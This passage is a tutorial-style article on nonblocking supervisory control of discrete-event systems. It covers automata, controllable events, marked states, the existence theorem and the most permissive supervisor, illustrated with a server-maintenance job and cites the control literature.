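# Nonblocking supervisors: keeping a marked state reachable in discrete-event systems and in AI agents

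## What is a discrete-event system, and what can a supervisor do to it?

Supervisory control theory is a branch of control engineering that studies systems that jump from one state to another, and rules that keep them within bounds by forbidding some of the jumps. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham began it at the University of Toronto in the early 1980s. Much of the theory concerns *nonblocking* supervision, which requires that from every state the system can reach under its rules, some permitted path leads to a state the designer has marked as a finished task, a safe resting point or a home state.

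A discrete-event system evolves through abrupt events at irregular and possibly unknown intervals, such as when a customer joins a queue, a machine breaks down, or a packet goes out over a network (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*). Its state stays the same between events. A furnace's temperature, by contrast, changes continuously, so an engineer would describe it with a differential equation. The same object can often be described both ways. In *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, Cai (2024) remarks that a driver going home thinks about which intersection to turn at and when to change lanes, rather than solving differential equations. Cai also counts software among the natural subjects of the theory, with examples ranging from communication protocols and database control to ChatGPT prompting.

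The theory mostly uses what Ramadge and Wonham call a logical model, which includes the order of events but not their times. This simplification is reasonable when the question is whether something can happen at all, or in what order. For questions about timing, engineers use other models, such as timed Petri nets or, when they also need probabilities, Markov chains and queueing networks.

### The automaton

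The standard logical model is a finite automaton, which on paper is a set of circles (the states) joined by labelled arrows (the events). Written out, it has five components:

G = (Q, Σ, δ, q0, Qm)

Q is the finite set of states, and Σ is the finite set of events. The transition function δ takes a state and an event and returns the next state. The system starts in the initial state q0, and Qm is the subset of Q containing the marked states. Cai interprets each state as something that lasts, such as an activity or a location, and each event as instantaneous. δ is undefined for many pairs of state and event because most events can occur only in some states. For example, an idle printer cannot finish a job. Control engineers call the thing they want to control the *plant*, and G models everything the plant could do if nothing were forbidden.

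A maintenance job on a server is a simple example of a plant. The job starts in Idle, its only marked state. A person or program stages an upgrade, and the next event is either withdrawing the upgrade or deleting the old backup to make room for it. A restart follows the deletion. If the restart works, the job returns to Idle. If it fails, the server stays down with no backup to restore it from, and the job is in a state called Lost, which no event leads out of.

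| From | Event | To | Can a supervisor forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | stage | Staged | yes |
| Staged | unstage | Idle | yes |
| Staged | delete | BackupDeleted | yes |
| BackupDeleted | restart | Restarting | yes |
| Restarting | ok | Idle | no |
| Restarting | fail | Lost | no |

For a given state and event, δ returns a single next state, so one event cannot represent a restart that sometimes works and sometimes fails. The modeller has to split it into the command, restart, and a separate event for the outcome, ok or fail. This requires an extra state, Restarting, but it also lets the modeller treat the command and its outcome differently, as in the last column of the table.

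To talk about whole runs of the system one needs sequences of events. A finite sequence is a *string*, the empty string is ε, and Σ* is the set of all strings over Σ. The transition function extends from single events to strings in the obvious way: δ(q, ε) = q, and δ(q, sσ) = δ(δ(q, s), σ) wherever the right-hand side has a value. Two sets of strings then describe the plant:

- L(G), the set of all strings s for which δ(q0, s) has a value. These are the sequences the plant can generate from its initial state.
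- Lm(G), the set of those strings in L(G) that end in a marked state.

Computer scientists call any set of strings a *language*, and the control literature has taken over the word. For the maintenance job both languages are short enough to write down. With + for "or" and * for "repeated any number of times, including none",

Lm(G) = (stage unstage + stage delete restart ok)*

L(G) = Lm(G) (ε + stage + stage delete + stage delete restart + stage delete restart fail)

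Every possible history of the job consists of zero or more completed rounds, followed by at most one round that has not returned to Idle. The string "stage restart" is in neither language because the model has no restart arrow from Staged. Any beginning of a string in L(G) is also in L(G), because a plant that produces a sequence must first produce its earlier parts.

Ramadge and Wonham interpret the strings in Lm(G), which lead to marked states, as completed tasks or sequences of completed tasks, and add that the system may well continue afterward. Their first example is a machine with the states Idle, Working and Down, where Idle is marked. Its marked strings are complete work cycles, some of which include a breakdown and a repair. The maintenance job can likewise pass through Idle any number of times.

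Neither language shows how often events occur, so G is the same whether a restart fails once in a million attempts or every second time.

### Controllable and uncontrollable events

To add control, the theory divides Σ into the controllable events Σc, which an outside agent can prevent, and the uncontrollable events Σu, which it cannot. Ramadge and Wonham list machine breakdowns, lost packets and external disturbances as typical uncontrollable events. In the maintenance job, Σc = {stage, unstage, delete, restart} and Σu = {ok, fail}.

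Whether an event is controllable depends on the equipment around the plant as much as on the event itself. Cai gives the example of a warehouse robot that drives between areas, with traffic lights on some of the routes. A move to the right is controllable on a route with a light and uncontrollable on a route without one, so the model needs two event labels for the same physical movement. Installing another light would change a transition's label from an event in Σu to one in Σc.

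An engineer can therefore misclassify an event as controllable or uncontrollable, and the mathematics will not reveal the error. Cai also describes a printer whose owner wants it never to break down. It is easy to draw an automaton for that requirement by deleting the Broken state, but no supervisor can enforce it, because breakdown is uncontrollable. If the modeller had mistakenly put breakdown in Σc, the theory would have produced a supervisor that forbids breakdowns, but the printer would still have broken down.

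### The supervisor and the closed loop

A supervisor is a rule that determines which events may occur next after each history of events. Formally, it is a function S that assigns to each string s in L(G) a set S(s) ⊆ Σ of allowed events. This set must include all uncontrollable events, so Σu ⊆ S(s). Some works, including Cai's and *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2026), instead have the function return the controllable events to disable, which gives the same information. The 2026 paper otherwise keeps the 1980s definitions of the automaton and the division of events.

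The plant and the supervisor then run together. At the start, with no events yet, the supervisor issues S(ε). For the maintenance job this could be {stage, ok, fail}. The events ok and fail belong to the set because they have to, although neither can occur in Idle. The next event must be both possible in the plant and allowed by the supervisor, which leaves stage. When stage occurs, the supervisor sees it and issues S(stage), and so on. The plant under the supervisor is the *closed loop*, S/G for short, and two rules generate its language:

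- ε is in L(S/G).
- If s is in L(S/G), then sσ is in L(S/G) exactly when sσ is in L(G) and σ is in S(s).

The marked strings of the closed loop are the plant's marked strings that the supervisor still allows, so Lm(S/G) = L(S/G) ∩ Lm(G). If marked strings represent completed tasks, this set contains the tasks that the plant can still complete under supervision.

Although the plant has only a few states, the supervisor's rule depends on the whole history because the current state is often, but not always, enough to decide what to allow. Cai gives an example in which the owner of the printer wants to repair it after the first breakdown and sell it after the second. The printer is in the same state, Broken, both times, so the supervisor must remember whether it has broken down before.

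Such a memory can be small. A supervisor can itself be an automaton that runs alongside the plant, changes state with each event and has a list of allowed events for each state. Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Every door is one-way and serves only one of the animals, and the supervisor can close all of them except one cat door. The animals must never be in the same room, and it must always be possible for both to return to their starting rooms. The plant has 25 states, one for each pair of positions, but the supervisor needs only two. When both animals are in their starting rooms, each has an open door. If the cat leaves first, the mouse stays shut in its room while the cat wanders through the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the cat stays shut in, and the mouse may enter only rooms from which it can get back.

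### Forbidding without forcing

In both cases the supervisor only opens and closes doors, and it cannot make an animal move. This is the most important restriction in the classical theory. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) explain in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, a short history of the field, that the founders chose the word "supervisor" because a "controller" is conventionally an agent that forces.

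When the maintenance job is in Staged, a designer who wants it to return to Idle can have the supervisor forbid delete. That leaves only unstage, but the supervisor cannot force unstage to occur, and the model doesn't specify when or whether it will. The supervisor has no influence in Restarting, because both events there are uncontrollable and every set S(s) contains them. It has to do anything it will do about a failed restart before the job enters Restarting.

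A supervisor that can only forbid events can easily be safe but useless. If it forbade every controllable event, the maintenance job would stay in Idle forever. Wonham and colleagues report that such trivial solutions led to a further demand that the supervisor leave the plant as much freedom as the requirements permit.

Supervisory control theory assumes a plant that produces events spontaneously until something stops it. Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, cite engineers' objection that most real systems take commands as inputs and give responses. They see two problems with this mismatch. First, a supervisor that is correct in theory does not necessarily yield a correct implementation, and the most notorious failures involve nonblocking. Second, freedom is lost because the supervisor has to account for every event the plant might produce, including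 ones that a timely command would have prevented.

They address this by adding *forcible* events, which the supervisor can trigger and which then preempt all other events, including uncontrollable ones. A supervisor may be able to force an event that it cannot forbid. In their example, an airport can order a plane to land within fifteen minutes, but nobody can forbid it to land eventually, so landing is both forcible and uncontrollable. Tong and Cai (2026), in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, say forcing is essential for an emergency shutdown because the halt must come before any other pending event.

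The classical theory leaves out forcing, but Wonham and colleagues maintain that one can model it within the theory when needed. Reniers and Cai point out that the known way to do this can enlarge the model. Forcing also helps only where there is a useful event to force. In the maintenance job, forcing unstage would get the job out of Staged, but forcing would not help in Restarting unless somebody first built an abort command into the server.

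### Where the theory came from

Wonham and colleagues took part in the history they recount, and they warn that it reflects their own perspective. By their account, control theory around 1980 was mature but designed for systems that obey differential equations, and its main users were the process industries and the space programmes. Discrete-event systems were a separate area, in which people who worked on factories, traffic or databases used simulation or analysed the systems with queues, Markov chains and Petri nets. Designers often wrote pseudo-code by hand and alternated trial and error with informal verification. Control engineers lacked formal synthesis, a method that derives the controller from a model and a requirement. The area had no standard problem comparable to optimal control, and often no clear line between the controller and the plant.

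Ramadge and Wonham presented their answer at a workshop in Rome in June 1981. They published it as *Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Processes* (1982) and also published a two-page conference paper, *Supervision of Discrete Event Processes* (1982). The University of Toronto's *Wonham Publications* (2022) dates Ramadge's doctoral thesis under Wonham to May 1983. Their approach drew mostly on existing ideas. Finite automata and their languages came from computer science, and the search for a unique largest solution came from Wonham's earlier work on linear systems. André Arnold and Maurice Nivat had anticipated parts of the approach in 1980, but the two groups did not learn of each other's work until 1992.

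The reception ranged from indifference to hostility. Computer scientists found the use of automata trivial, control theorists found it impractical, and an anonymous reviewer for a leading journal declared that finite automata "have no place in control engineering." The *SIAM Journal on Control and Optimization*, the third journal to receive the full paper, accepted it as a contribution to optimal control. Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987) reduces the question of whether a suitable supervisor exists to finding a largest language of a certain kind. The 1989 survey, with the cat and the mouse, followed in the *Proceedings of the IEEE*. There Ramadge and Wonham argue that intuitive and ad hoc solutions worked well enough while man-made systems were simple, but that computers had made the systems too complex for such solutions. They consider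 the separation of the plant from the control the main advantage of their model, because a synthesis problem can't be stated and solved without it.

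## What exactly does nonblocking require, and who chooses the marked states?

After a failed restart, the maintenance job is in Lost, and no later event can bring it back to Idle. A nonblocking system has no such dead ends. The property has two definitions in the literature, one in terms of strings and one in terms of states.

The string definition uses the *prefix closure* of a language K, which is the set of all beginnings of strings in K, including the whole strings. Most works write it as a bar over K; here it is pre(K). The set pre(Lm(G)) therefore contains every history that the plant can still extend to a marked string. All these histories belong to L(G), and Ramadge and Wonham call G nonblocking if the two sets are equal:

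L(G) = pre(Lm(G))

In the maintenance job, the string "stage delete restart" passes this test because adding "ok" makes it a marked string. The string "stage delete restart fail" is in L(G), but no marked string begins with it, so the job is *blocking*.

A state is *reachable* if some string leads to it from q0, and *coreachable* if some string leads from it to a marked state. In the state definition, G is nonblocking if every reachable state is coreachable, so unreachable states don't matter. In one version of Cai's warehouse example, a door keeps the robot out of the human workers' station, so it makes no difference whether the robot could get from there to the drop-off point.

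The two definitions are equivalent. Suppose every reachable state is coreachable, and take any string s in L(G). It leads to a reachable state q, and some string t leads from q to a marked state. Then st is in Lm(G), so its prefix s is in pre(Lm(G)). Conversely, suppose L(G) = pre(Lm(G)), and take any reachable state q. Some string s leads to q, and s is a prefix of some marked string st. Running t from q therefore ends in a marked state, so q is coreachable.

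The last step works only because δ returns a single next state. Suppose the modeller had left out ok and fail and drawn restart as one event that can lead to either Idle or Lost. The string "stage delete restart" would then count as marked because it can end in Idle. The two languages would be equal, even though the job could still get stuck in Lost. *Generalised Nonblocking* (Malik and Leduc, 2008) allows such *nondeterministic* automata and uses the state definition.

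Computation tree logic, a formal language for systems whose future can branch, expresses nonblocking as AG EF marked, which means that from every reachable state (AG), some path leads to a marked state (EF). The system might never take that path. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017) reserves the word *liveness* for the stronger guarantee that the system will keep returning to a marked state.

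A supervisor is nonblocking if its closed loop is. Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016) point out in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* that the path to a marked state has to exist in S/G, so a path that the supervisor forbids does not count. Suppose a supervisor for the maintenance job allows stage but forbids both unstage and delete. Staged is coreachable in the plant, but in the closed loop the job can never leave it. A supervisor that forbids only delete is nonblocking. It makes Lost unreachable, but it cannot give Lost a way out, because supervisors can only remove arrows.

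Forbidding as much as possible can make the closed loop blocking. In one example from Ehlers and colleagues, an uncontrollable event takes the plant to an unmarked state that it can leave only through controllable events. The most restrictive supervisor forbids all of those events, which creates a dead end that the plant did not have.

### Deadlock and livelock

A system can block in two ways. One is *deadlock*, in which the system reaches an unmarked state where no event is possible. Suppose a file-copying program has the states Idle, Copying and Full, and only Idle is marked. The event start leads from Idle to Copying, and done leads back. If the disk fills up, the program moves from Copying to Full and stays there because no event is possible.

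Suppose a program sends requests to a computer that has been permanently switched off. Its states are Idle, Waiting and Resending, and again only Idle is marked. The event send leads from Idle to Waiting, timeout leads from Waiting to Resending, and resend leads back to Waiting. After the first request, the program alternates between Waiting and Resending and can never return to Idle, which is called a *livelock*. Adding a reply event from Waiting to Idle would make the program nonblocking, even though it could still time out any number of times.

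A search for states without outgoing arrows finds deadlocks but misses livelocks, in which events keep occurring. Ehlers and colleagues describe a livelock as a set of states, none of which is marked, that the system can move between but never leave.

A system can lose its last path to a marked state well before either kind of trouble is visible. If the event ok did not exist, the maintenance job could no longer reach a marked state once it deleted the backup, two events before it reached Lost. BackupDeleted and Restarting would be blocking states, though not deadlocks.

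A system can stop permanently in a marked state without violating nonblocking. The empty string leads from a marked state to itself, so every marked state is coreachable, even if no event leads out of it. Ehlers and colleagues call any state without outgoing events a deadlock state, while Cai uses the term only if the state is also blocking. Under either definition, a modeller could make the maintenance job nonblocking by marking Lost, even though the server would still be down with no backup.

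### What the marks mean

The designer chooses the marked states, and the theory takes them as given. Keiren and Reniers (2025), in *A Formal Comparison of Controllability Definitions for Deterministic and Nondeterministic Automata*, mention stable states and completed tasks as typical choices. No rule settles the choice, and even textbook examples differ. Ramadge and Wonham's machine and Cai's printer both have an idle, a working and a broken state. Ramadge and Wonham mark only the idle state, whereas Cai also marks the working state because the printer is operating normally there. Both models are nonblocking. However, if the printer could not stop printing once it started a job, it would be blocking under Ramadge and Wonham's choice and nonblocking under Cai's.

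For the maintenance job without a supervisor, some possible choices are:

| Marked states | What nonblocking then means | Is the job nonblocking? |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | It can always get back to the start | No |
| Staged | It can always get to a staged upgrade | No |
| Idle and Lost | It can always get back to the start or lose the server for good | Yes |
| All states | Nothing | Yes |

When the initial state is the only marked state, nonblocking means that the system can always return to where it started, a property called *reversibility*. It can then get from any reachable state to any other by going through the initial state. Marking only the initial state is a natural choice for machines that repeat a cycle. However, returning to that state guarantees only the conditions that the model tracks. For example, a successful restart returns the maintenance job to Idle even though the old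 backup no longer exists, because the model uses the same Idle state whether or not the backup exists.

A program that handles a single request might have to send a letter, which it can't take back, so reversibility would be the wrong requirement. Its designer could instead mark three kinds of ending: "finished", "stopped without acting" and "handed to a human". Nonblocking then requires that the program can always reach at least one of these endings, but it allows irreversible steps.

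Engineers can also express other familiar properties of manufacturing systems as nonblocking by choosing which states to mark. *A structural approach to the nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Feng, Cai and Wonham, 2009) lists freedom from deadlock, liveness and reversibility among these properties. For example, to check a finished model for states in which nothing can happen, one can mark every state that has an outgoing arrow. The system is then nonblocking exactly when it cannot reach a state with no outgoing arrow. This marking is less suitable for designing a supervisor, because the supervisor might forbid every event in a state that would still count as marked.

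In the standard theory, a supervisor cannot change which states are marked. Ehlers and colleagues give the example of a plant in which a controllable event can occur twice, with a marked state after each occurrence. If the designer wants only the double occurrence to count as a completed task, no nonblocking supervisor can achieve this, because the plant must pass through the first marked state to reach the second. Alternatively, the requirement can determine the marks. *Quantitatively Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses such a *marking* supervisor, under which a string counts as complete only if it belongs to a language the designer specifies.

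### When one mark is not enough

Plain nonblocking requires only a path to some marked state, no matter which. So if the program with three endings can hand its request to a human from every state, it is nonblocking even if it reaches a point from which it can never finish a request itself.

The same problem arises whenever a system has several tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe a delivery vehicle that moves between six zones and serves customers in two of them, both marked. If the vehicle could take a one-way road that permanently cut it off from one group of customers, the model would still be nonblocking as long as the vehicle could still reach the other group.

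Marking only the states in which everything is going well at once can fail, because such states may not exist. Malik and Leduc illustrate this with the dining philosophers, a standard problem in computer science. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. Marking the state in which all five are thinking is too weak, since a system in which nobody ever eats would pass. There are too few forks for all five to eat at once, so no such state exists to mark. Malik and Leduc instead run the nonblocking check five times, each time marking the states in which a different philosopher is eating.

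*Multitasking supervisory control* builds such separate requirements into the design of the supervisor. De Queiroz, Cury and Wonham (2005), in *Multitasking Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, replace the single set of marked states with colours, one for each class of task. A state can have several colours or none. If Lc(G) is the set of strings that end in a state with colour c, then G is *strongly nonblocking* for a set of colours B when

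L(G) = pre(Lc(G)) for every colour c in B.

For each class of task, every history must therefore have a continuation that completes a task of that class. No single state has to have all the colours. The requirement also applies to a history that has just completed a task, so after a task of one class the system can always go on to complete a task of any other.

Schmidt, de Queiroz and Cury (2007), in *Hierarchical and Decentralized Multitasking Control of Discrete Event Systems*, apply this to a hypothetical factory with eight devices and eight buffers that each hold one part. The factory makes blocks with a conical pin and blocks with a painted cylindrical pin, and each product has its own marking colour. With a single mark for both, the factory could lose the ability to make one product and still be nonblocking. Six more colours cover how the factory runs, including one for being able to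 operate the lathe and the mill at the same time and several for being able to empty particular buffers. The plant has 3,456 states, and a single supervisor that meets all the requirements has 45,504.

Computing a supervisor takes more work with extra colours, because the algorithm has to test coreachability for each one. Some colours are redundant. *Redundant Tasks in Multitasking Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Schmidt and Cury, 2009) gives an example in which one colour means that a machine is processing a part and another means that the conveyor feeding it is empty. No supervisor can prevent the machine from finishing, and it cannot then process another part until the conveyor has been empty. A supervisor that keeps the first colour reachable therefore also keeps the second reachable, so the designer can drop the second.

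De Queiroz and colleagues also consider reversibility as a way to keep several tasks available. If the system can complete every task from its initial state and can always return to that state, it can always complete every task. But reversibility rules out every one-way step, including those that would leave all the tasks available.

Even with a single mark, nonblocking is sometimes too strict, because only certain states need a path to a marked state. Suppose a ticket office must be able to answer each request with either "sold" or "refused". Both answers should be possible when the request arrives, but it is fine for "sold" to become impossible once the office has given away the last seat. Malik and Leduc found this pattern in systems where a high-level module sends requests to a low-level one. Their *generalised nonblocking* uses two labels, α and ω, and requires a path to an ω-state from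 every reachable α-state. For the ticket office, α would label the states immediately after a request and ω the states in which "sold" is possible. If every state has the label α, the definition reduces to ordinary nonblocking.

Translating the generalised property into the ordinary one multiplies the number of states by a factor that grows with the number of α-states. Checking the generalised property directly is no harder than an ordinary nonblocking check. Neither label specifies which events may occur along the path. Ware and Malik address that separately in *Supervisory Control with Progressive Events*.

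The weaker requirement makes sense only if the designer does not mind what happens in the other states. If α labels only Staged and ω only Idle, the maintenance job meets the requirement without a supervisor, because it can always withdraw a staged upgrade. But it can still delete the backup, fail to restart and end up in Lost.

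## When does a nonblocking supervisor exist, and why is there a single most permissive one?

A designer could try to keep the maintenance job out of Lost by listing the task sequences that should remain possible. Such a list is a language K ⊆ Lm(G). No nonblocking supervisor can achieve exactly Lm(G), which contains every sequence of rounds that ends back in Idle. To allow "stage delete restart ok", a supervisor has to allow "stage delete restart", and then the restart can fail.

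### Controllability

A list can only work if uncontrollable events never lead out of it. Take any prefix of a string in K and add an uncontrollable event that the plant can generate at that point. K is *controllable* if the result is always a prefix of a string in K again. In symbols,

pre(K)Σu ∩ L(G) ⊆ pre(K)

The set pre(K)Σu contains every prefix of K followed by one uncontrollable event, and intersecting it with L(G) removes the strings the plant cannot generate.

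In the maintenance job, Lm(G) fails the test because "stage delete restart fail" is in L(G) but is not a prefix of any string in Lm(G). The smaller language (stage unstage)* passes because its prefixes lead only to Idle and Staged, where neither ok nor fail can occur.

An uncontrollable event can be harmful in one place and useful in another. *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* gives an example in which a robot has to reach a goal without entering a danger zone, and a disturbance d can push it off course in two places. The designer wants to allow three routes, acb, adf and bcf, but together they are not a controllable language because d would push the robot into the danger zone after ac. Removing acb leaves a controllable language. The supervisor then forbids both controllable events that could follow a, leaving only d, which takes the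 robot to a location one step from the goal. The robot completes this route only if the disturbance occurs, but that satisfies nonblocking, which requires only that a path to the goal be possible.

The definition covers only one uncontrollable event at a time, but Ziller and Cury prove by induction in *On the Supremal L-Controllable Sublanguage of a Non Prefix-Closed Language* that this is enough to prevent uncontrollable sequences of any length from leading out of pre(K). If one uncontrollable event leads from a prefix of K to another prefix of K, the condition applies again to the new prefix, and so on.

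### The existence theorem

Suppose the supervisor sees every event, and let K be a nonempty language contained in Lm(G). Ramadge and Wonham showed that a nonblocking supervisor S with Lm(S/G) = K exists if and only if

1. K is controllable, and
2. K = pre(K) ∩ Lm(G).

A language that meets condition 2 is *Lm(G)-closed*.

To see that the conditions are necessary, suppose S is such a supervisor. Because S is nonblocking, L(S/G) = pre(K). If an uncontrollable event can follow a string in pre(K), S has to allow it, so the longer string is also in pre(K). Therefore K is controllable. Substituting K and pre(K) into Lm(S/G) = L(S/G) ∩ Lm(G) gives condition 2.

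Conversely, suppose K meets both conditions. After each string s in pre(K), let the supervisor allow all uncontrollable events, plus those controllable events σ for which sσ is in pre(K). The closed loop starts with the empty string ε, which is in pre(K) because K is not empty. Each controllable event the supervisor allows keeps the string in pre(K) by construction, and each uncontrollable event keeps it there because K is controllable. The closed loop can also generate every string in pre(K), since the supervisor never forbids the next event of such a string. Hence L(S/G) = pre(K), and condition 2 gives Lm(S/G) = K. Every string the closed loop generates is then a prefix of a marked string, so the supervisor is nonblocking.

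Ramadge and Wonham state the theorem for nonblocking plants. The proof above does not use that assumption, so the theorem also covers the maintenance job.

### Marks that the supervisor cannot remove

A supervisor cannot unmark states, so whenever a string in K passes through a marked state, condition 2 requires that K also contain the part of the string up to that point.

*Controllable Sublanguages*, part of the documentation for a University of Erlangen-Nuremberg software library, gives an example with two machines and a buffer between them. The plant marks the state in which both machines are idle, but the designer counts the work as complete only if the buffer is also empty. When the first machine finishes its first part, both machines are idle and the buffer is full. The plant marks the string of events that leads to this state, but K does not contain it.

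One remedy is to shrink K to its largest Lm(G)-closed part. In this example, the second machine has nothing to work on until the first part is in the buffer, so every nonempty run in K passes through the unwanted mark. Only the empty string would remain, and the supervisor would never let the first machine start.

The other remedy is a marking supervisor, which defines the closed loop's marked language as L(S/G) ∩ K. When L(S/G) = pre(K), that language equals K whether or not K is Lm(G)-closed, so controllability alone is necessary and sufficient. The supervisor's marking changes only which strings count as complete, so if the plant's marks show where it may stop for good, the plant could still stop with a full buffer.

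Many requirements meet condition 2 automatically. Ehlers and colleagues show that if every prefix of a safe string is also safe, and K is the set of safe strings in Lm(G), then K is Lm(G)-closed. This covers every requirement that consists of a list of forbidden states.

### Why there is a largest solution

Often the language E that the designer wants is not controllable, and a supervisor can keep at most part of it. Because the union of controllable languages is controllable, E has a single largest controllable sublanguage, which contains all the others.

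Let K1 and K2 be controllable. Every prefix of a string in K1 ∪ K2 is a prefix of a string in K1 or K2, so pre(K1 ∪ K2) = pre(K1) ∪ pre(K2). Let s be any string in this set and σ any uncontrollable event for which sσ is in L(G). If s is in pre(K1), then sσ is in pre(K1) because K1 is controllable. The same argument applies if s is in pre(K2). In both cases sσ is in pre(K1 ∪ K2), so K1 ∪ K2 is controllable.

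Unions also preserve Lm(G)-closure, since

(pre(K1) ∪ pre(K2)) ∩ Lm(G) = (pre(K1) ∩ Lm(G)) ∪ (pre(K2) ∩ Lm(G)) = K1 ∪ K2.

Both arguments work for any number of languages, even infinitely many, so the union of *all* controllable and Lm(G)-closed languages contained in E is itself controllable and Lm(G)-closed. It contains every other such language in E. It always exists, though it may be empty. For the maintenance job with E = Lm(G), it is (stage unstage)*.

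Ziller and Cury recall a version of the problem in which the designer specifies a minimum language A as well as a maximum E, and the supervisor must satisfy A ⊆ Lm(S/G) ⊆ E. A nonblocking supervisor exists exactly when the largest language contains A. The maintenance job fails this test if A includes "stage delete restart ok", so no supervisor can allow upgrades and also guarantee that the job can always return to Idle. The designer would have to change the plant, for example by adding a way to restore a server after a failed restart.

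Combining the rules of two supervisors takes more care than combining their languages. Suppose the maintenance job must never delete its backup. One supervisor forbids stage but always allows delete, which is safe because the job never leaves Idle. Another allows stage but forbids delete. A supervisor that allows whatever either of them allows would let the job delete the backup. Ehlers and colleagues give a similar example and avoid the problem by having each supervisor forbid all controllable events after any history that it would have prevented. The first supervisor then also forbids delete after stage, so the combination is safe.

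### The largest safe recoverable set

Designers often start from a set P of permitted states instead of a language. If the requirement depends on the past, as with the printer that its owner sells after the second breakdown, the modeller can split states so that each one encodes the relevant history. Ehlers and colleagues prove that building the requirement into the plant this way does not change the solutions.

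Call a subset X of P *recoverable* if

- no uncontrollable event leads from a state in X to a state outside X, and
- from every state in X, some path leads to a marked state without leaving X.

If X and Y are recoverable, so is X ∪ Y. From any state in X, uncontrollable events lead only to states in X, and some path inside X leads to a marked state. All of these states are also in X ∪ Y. The same reasoning applies to any state in Y. The union of all recoverable subsets of P is therefore recoverable, and it is the *largest safe recoverable set*, K↑. Ramadge and Wonham use the same symbol for the largest controllable language.

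In the maintenance job, let P contain every state except Lost. Restarting cannot belong to a recoverable set, because fail leads from it to Lost. BackupDeleted cannot belong to one either, because its only path to Idle goes through Restarting. That leaves Idle and Staged, which form a recoverable set, so K↑ = {Idle, Staged}. In larger plants, an algorithm can find K↑ by repeatedly removing states that violate one of the two conditions.

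If q0 is in K↑, a supervisor can allow exactly those controllable events that lead to states in K↑. The closed loop then never leaves K↑ and can still follow every path inside it, so the supervisor is nonblocking.

No nonblocking supervisor that keeps the plant in P can allow more than the one built from K↑. Let R be the set of states that the closed loop can visit under any such supervisor. Uncontrollable events cannot lead out of R, because the supervisor has to allow them. From every state in R, the closed loop can reach a marked state without leaving R. R is therefore recoverable, so it lies inside K↑. Every event that can happen under this supervisor leads to a state in K↑, so the supervisor built from K↑ also allows it. The argument also covers supervisors that remember the whole history, so extra memory does not let a supervisor allow more once the states record everything that the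 requirement depends on.

### Maximal permissiveness

Ehlers and colleagues call a supervisor *maximally permissive* if no other supervisor that meets the same requirements is strictly more permissive. One supervisor is strictly more permissive than another if it allows at least the same events after every history and more after some. This definition alone would permit several maximally permissive supervisors, each allowing something that the others forbid. The union argument rules this out, so the maximally permissive supervisor allows everything that any safe nonblocking supervisor allows. Supervisors can still differ over events that cannot occur, such as restart in Idle, but these differences don't affect the closed loop.

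For the maintenance job, the most permissive supervisor forbids delete and no other event that could happen. The job can stage and withdraw upgrades any number of times, but it can never install one.

Ramadge and Wonham warn that a supervisory control problem may have no single best solution when communication takes time, events can occur simultaneously, or the supervisor cannot see every event. When a single best solution does exist, they note, the search is simpler because there is only one natural solution to look for. Reniers and Cai show that a maximally permissive nonblocking supervisor still exists when supervisors can force events, provided the definition of controllability accounts for forcing.

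Requirements on infinite runs can also have no most permissive solution, as *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) illustrates. Suppose a supervisor must ensure that the maintenance job eventually stops staging and withdrawing upgrades. Whatever limit it sets on the number of rounds, another supervisor could allow one more. A supervisor that allowed everything these supervisors allow would have no limit, so the job could stage and withdraw upgrades forever. The union argument works for finite strings because at least one of the combined supervisors allows each string in full, but the combination can allow an infinite run that every individual supervisor would stop at some point.

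### Why intersections fail

A union of sets keeps all their paths, but an intersection can lose some of them. Suppose a parcel office is Empty until a parcel arrives, which moves it to Arrived and which no supervisor can prevent. The office then either stores the parcel or returns it, and every state except Arrived is marked. The sets {Empty, Arrived, Stored} and {Empty, Arrived, Returned} are both recoverable, but their intersection, {Empty, Arrived}, is not, because it contains no path from Arrived to a marked state.

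The same example shows that the intersection of two controllable languages may not be controllable. Both K1 = {ε, arrive store} and K2 = {ε, arrive return} are controllable, but their intersection is {ε}, which is not, because a parcel can arrive and "arrive" is not a prefix of ε. This office also has no single most restrictive nonblocking supervisor. A supervisor can forbid storing or forbid returning, but if it forbids both, an arriving parcel gets stuck.

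Ramadge and Wonham call two languages *nonconflicting* if pre(K1 ∩ K2) = pre(K1) ∩ pre(K2), which means that whenever they share a prefix, they also share a string that completes it. If two nonconflicting languages are controllable and Lm(G)-closed, so is their intersection. The two parcel languages conflict because they share the prefix "arrive" but no string that completes it. Two nonblocking supervisors can likewise block each other when they run together if their languages conflict.

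### When the initial state is outside K↑

If q0 is outside K↑, no safe nonblocking supervisor exists, even one with more memory or stricter rules. The closed loop always visits q0, and every state it can visit under such a supervisor must be in K↑.

Suppose somebody connects a supervisor to the maintenance job only after the job has deleted the backup, so BackupDeleted is the initial state. If the supervisor forbids restart, the job is stuck in an unmarked state. If it allows restart, the job can end up in Lost. No supervisor can solve this problem without a change to the plant, the requirement or the marks.

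In this situation the largest controllable language is empty, so it doesn't show the designer what to change. K↑ can be more informative because it may contain other states even when it does not contain q0. In *An Efficient Algorithm for the Computation of the Controllability Prefix of ∗-Languages*, Moor, Schmidt and Schmuck treat the states in K↑ as the winning states of a game in which the supervisor chooses which events to allow and the plant then picks one. The supervisor wins if every state the plant visits can still reach a marked state.

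In one example from Moor and colleagues, with a controllable event α and an uncontrollable event β, no supervisor can win from the initial state. A supervisor could win if the plant were unable to start with β, or if it could start with β but not with βββ. If the model simplifies a real plant, the designer should therefore check whether the plant can really start with β and with βββ. After an initial α, the plant is already in a winning state, so Moor and colleagues advise against modeling what follows in more detail.

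## How is the most permissive nonblocking supervisor computed?

The largest safe recoverable set, K↑, contains every state that a safe nonblocking supervisor could let the plant visit. An algorithm finds it by starting with all the states and deleting those that cannot belong to it:

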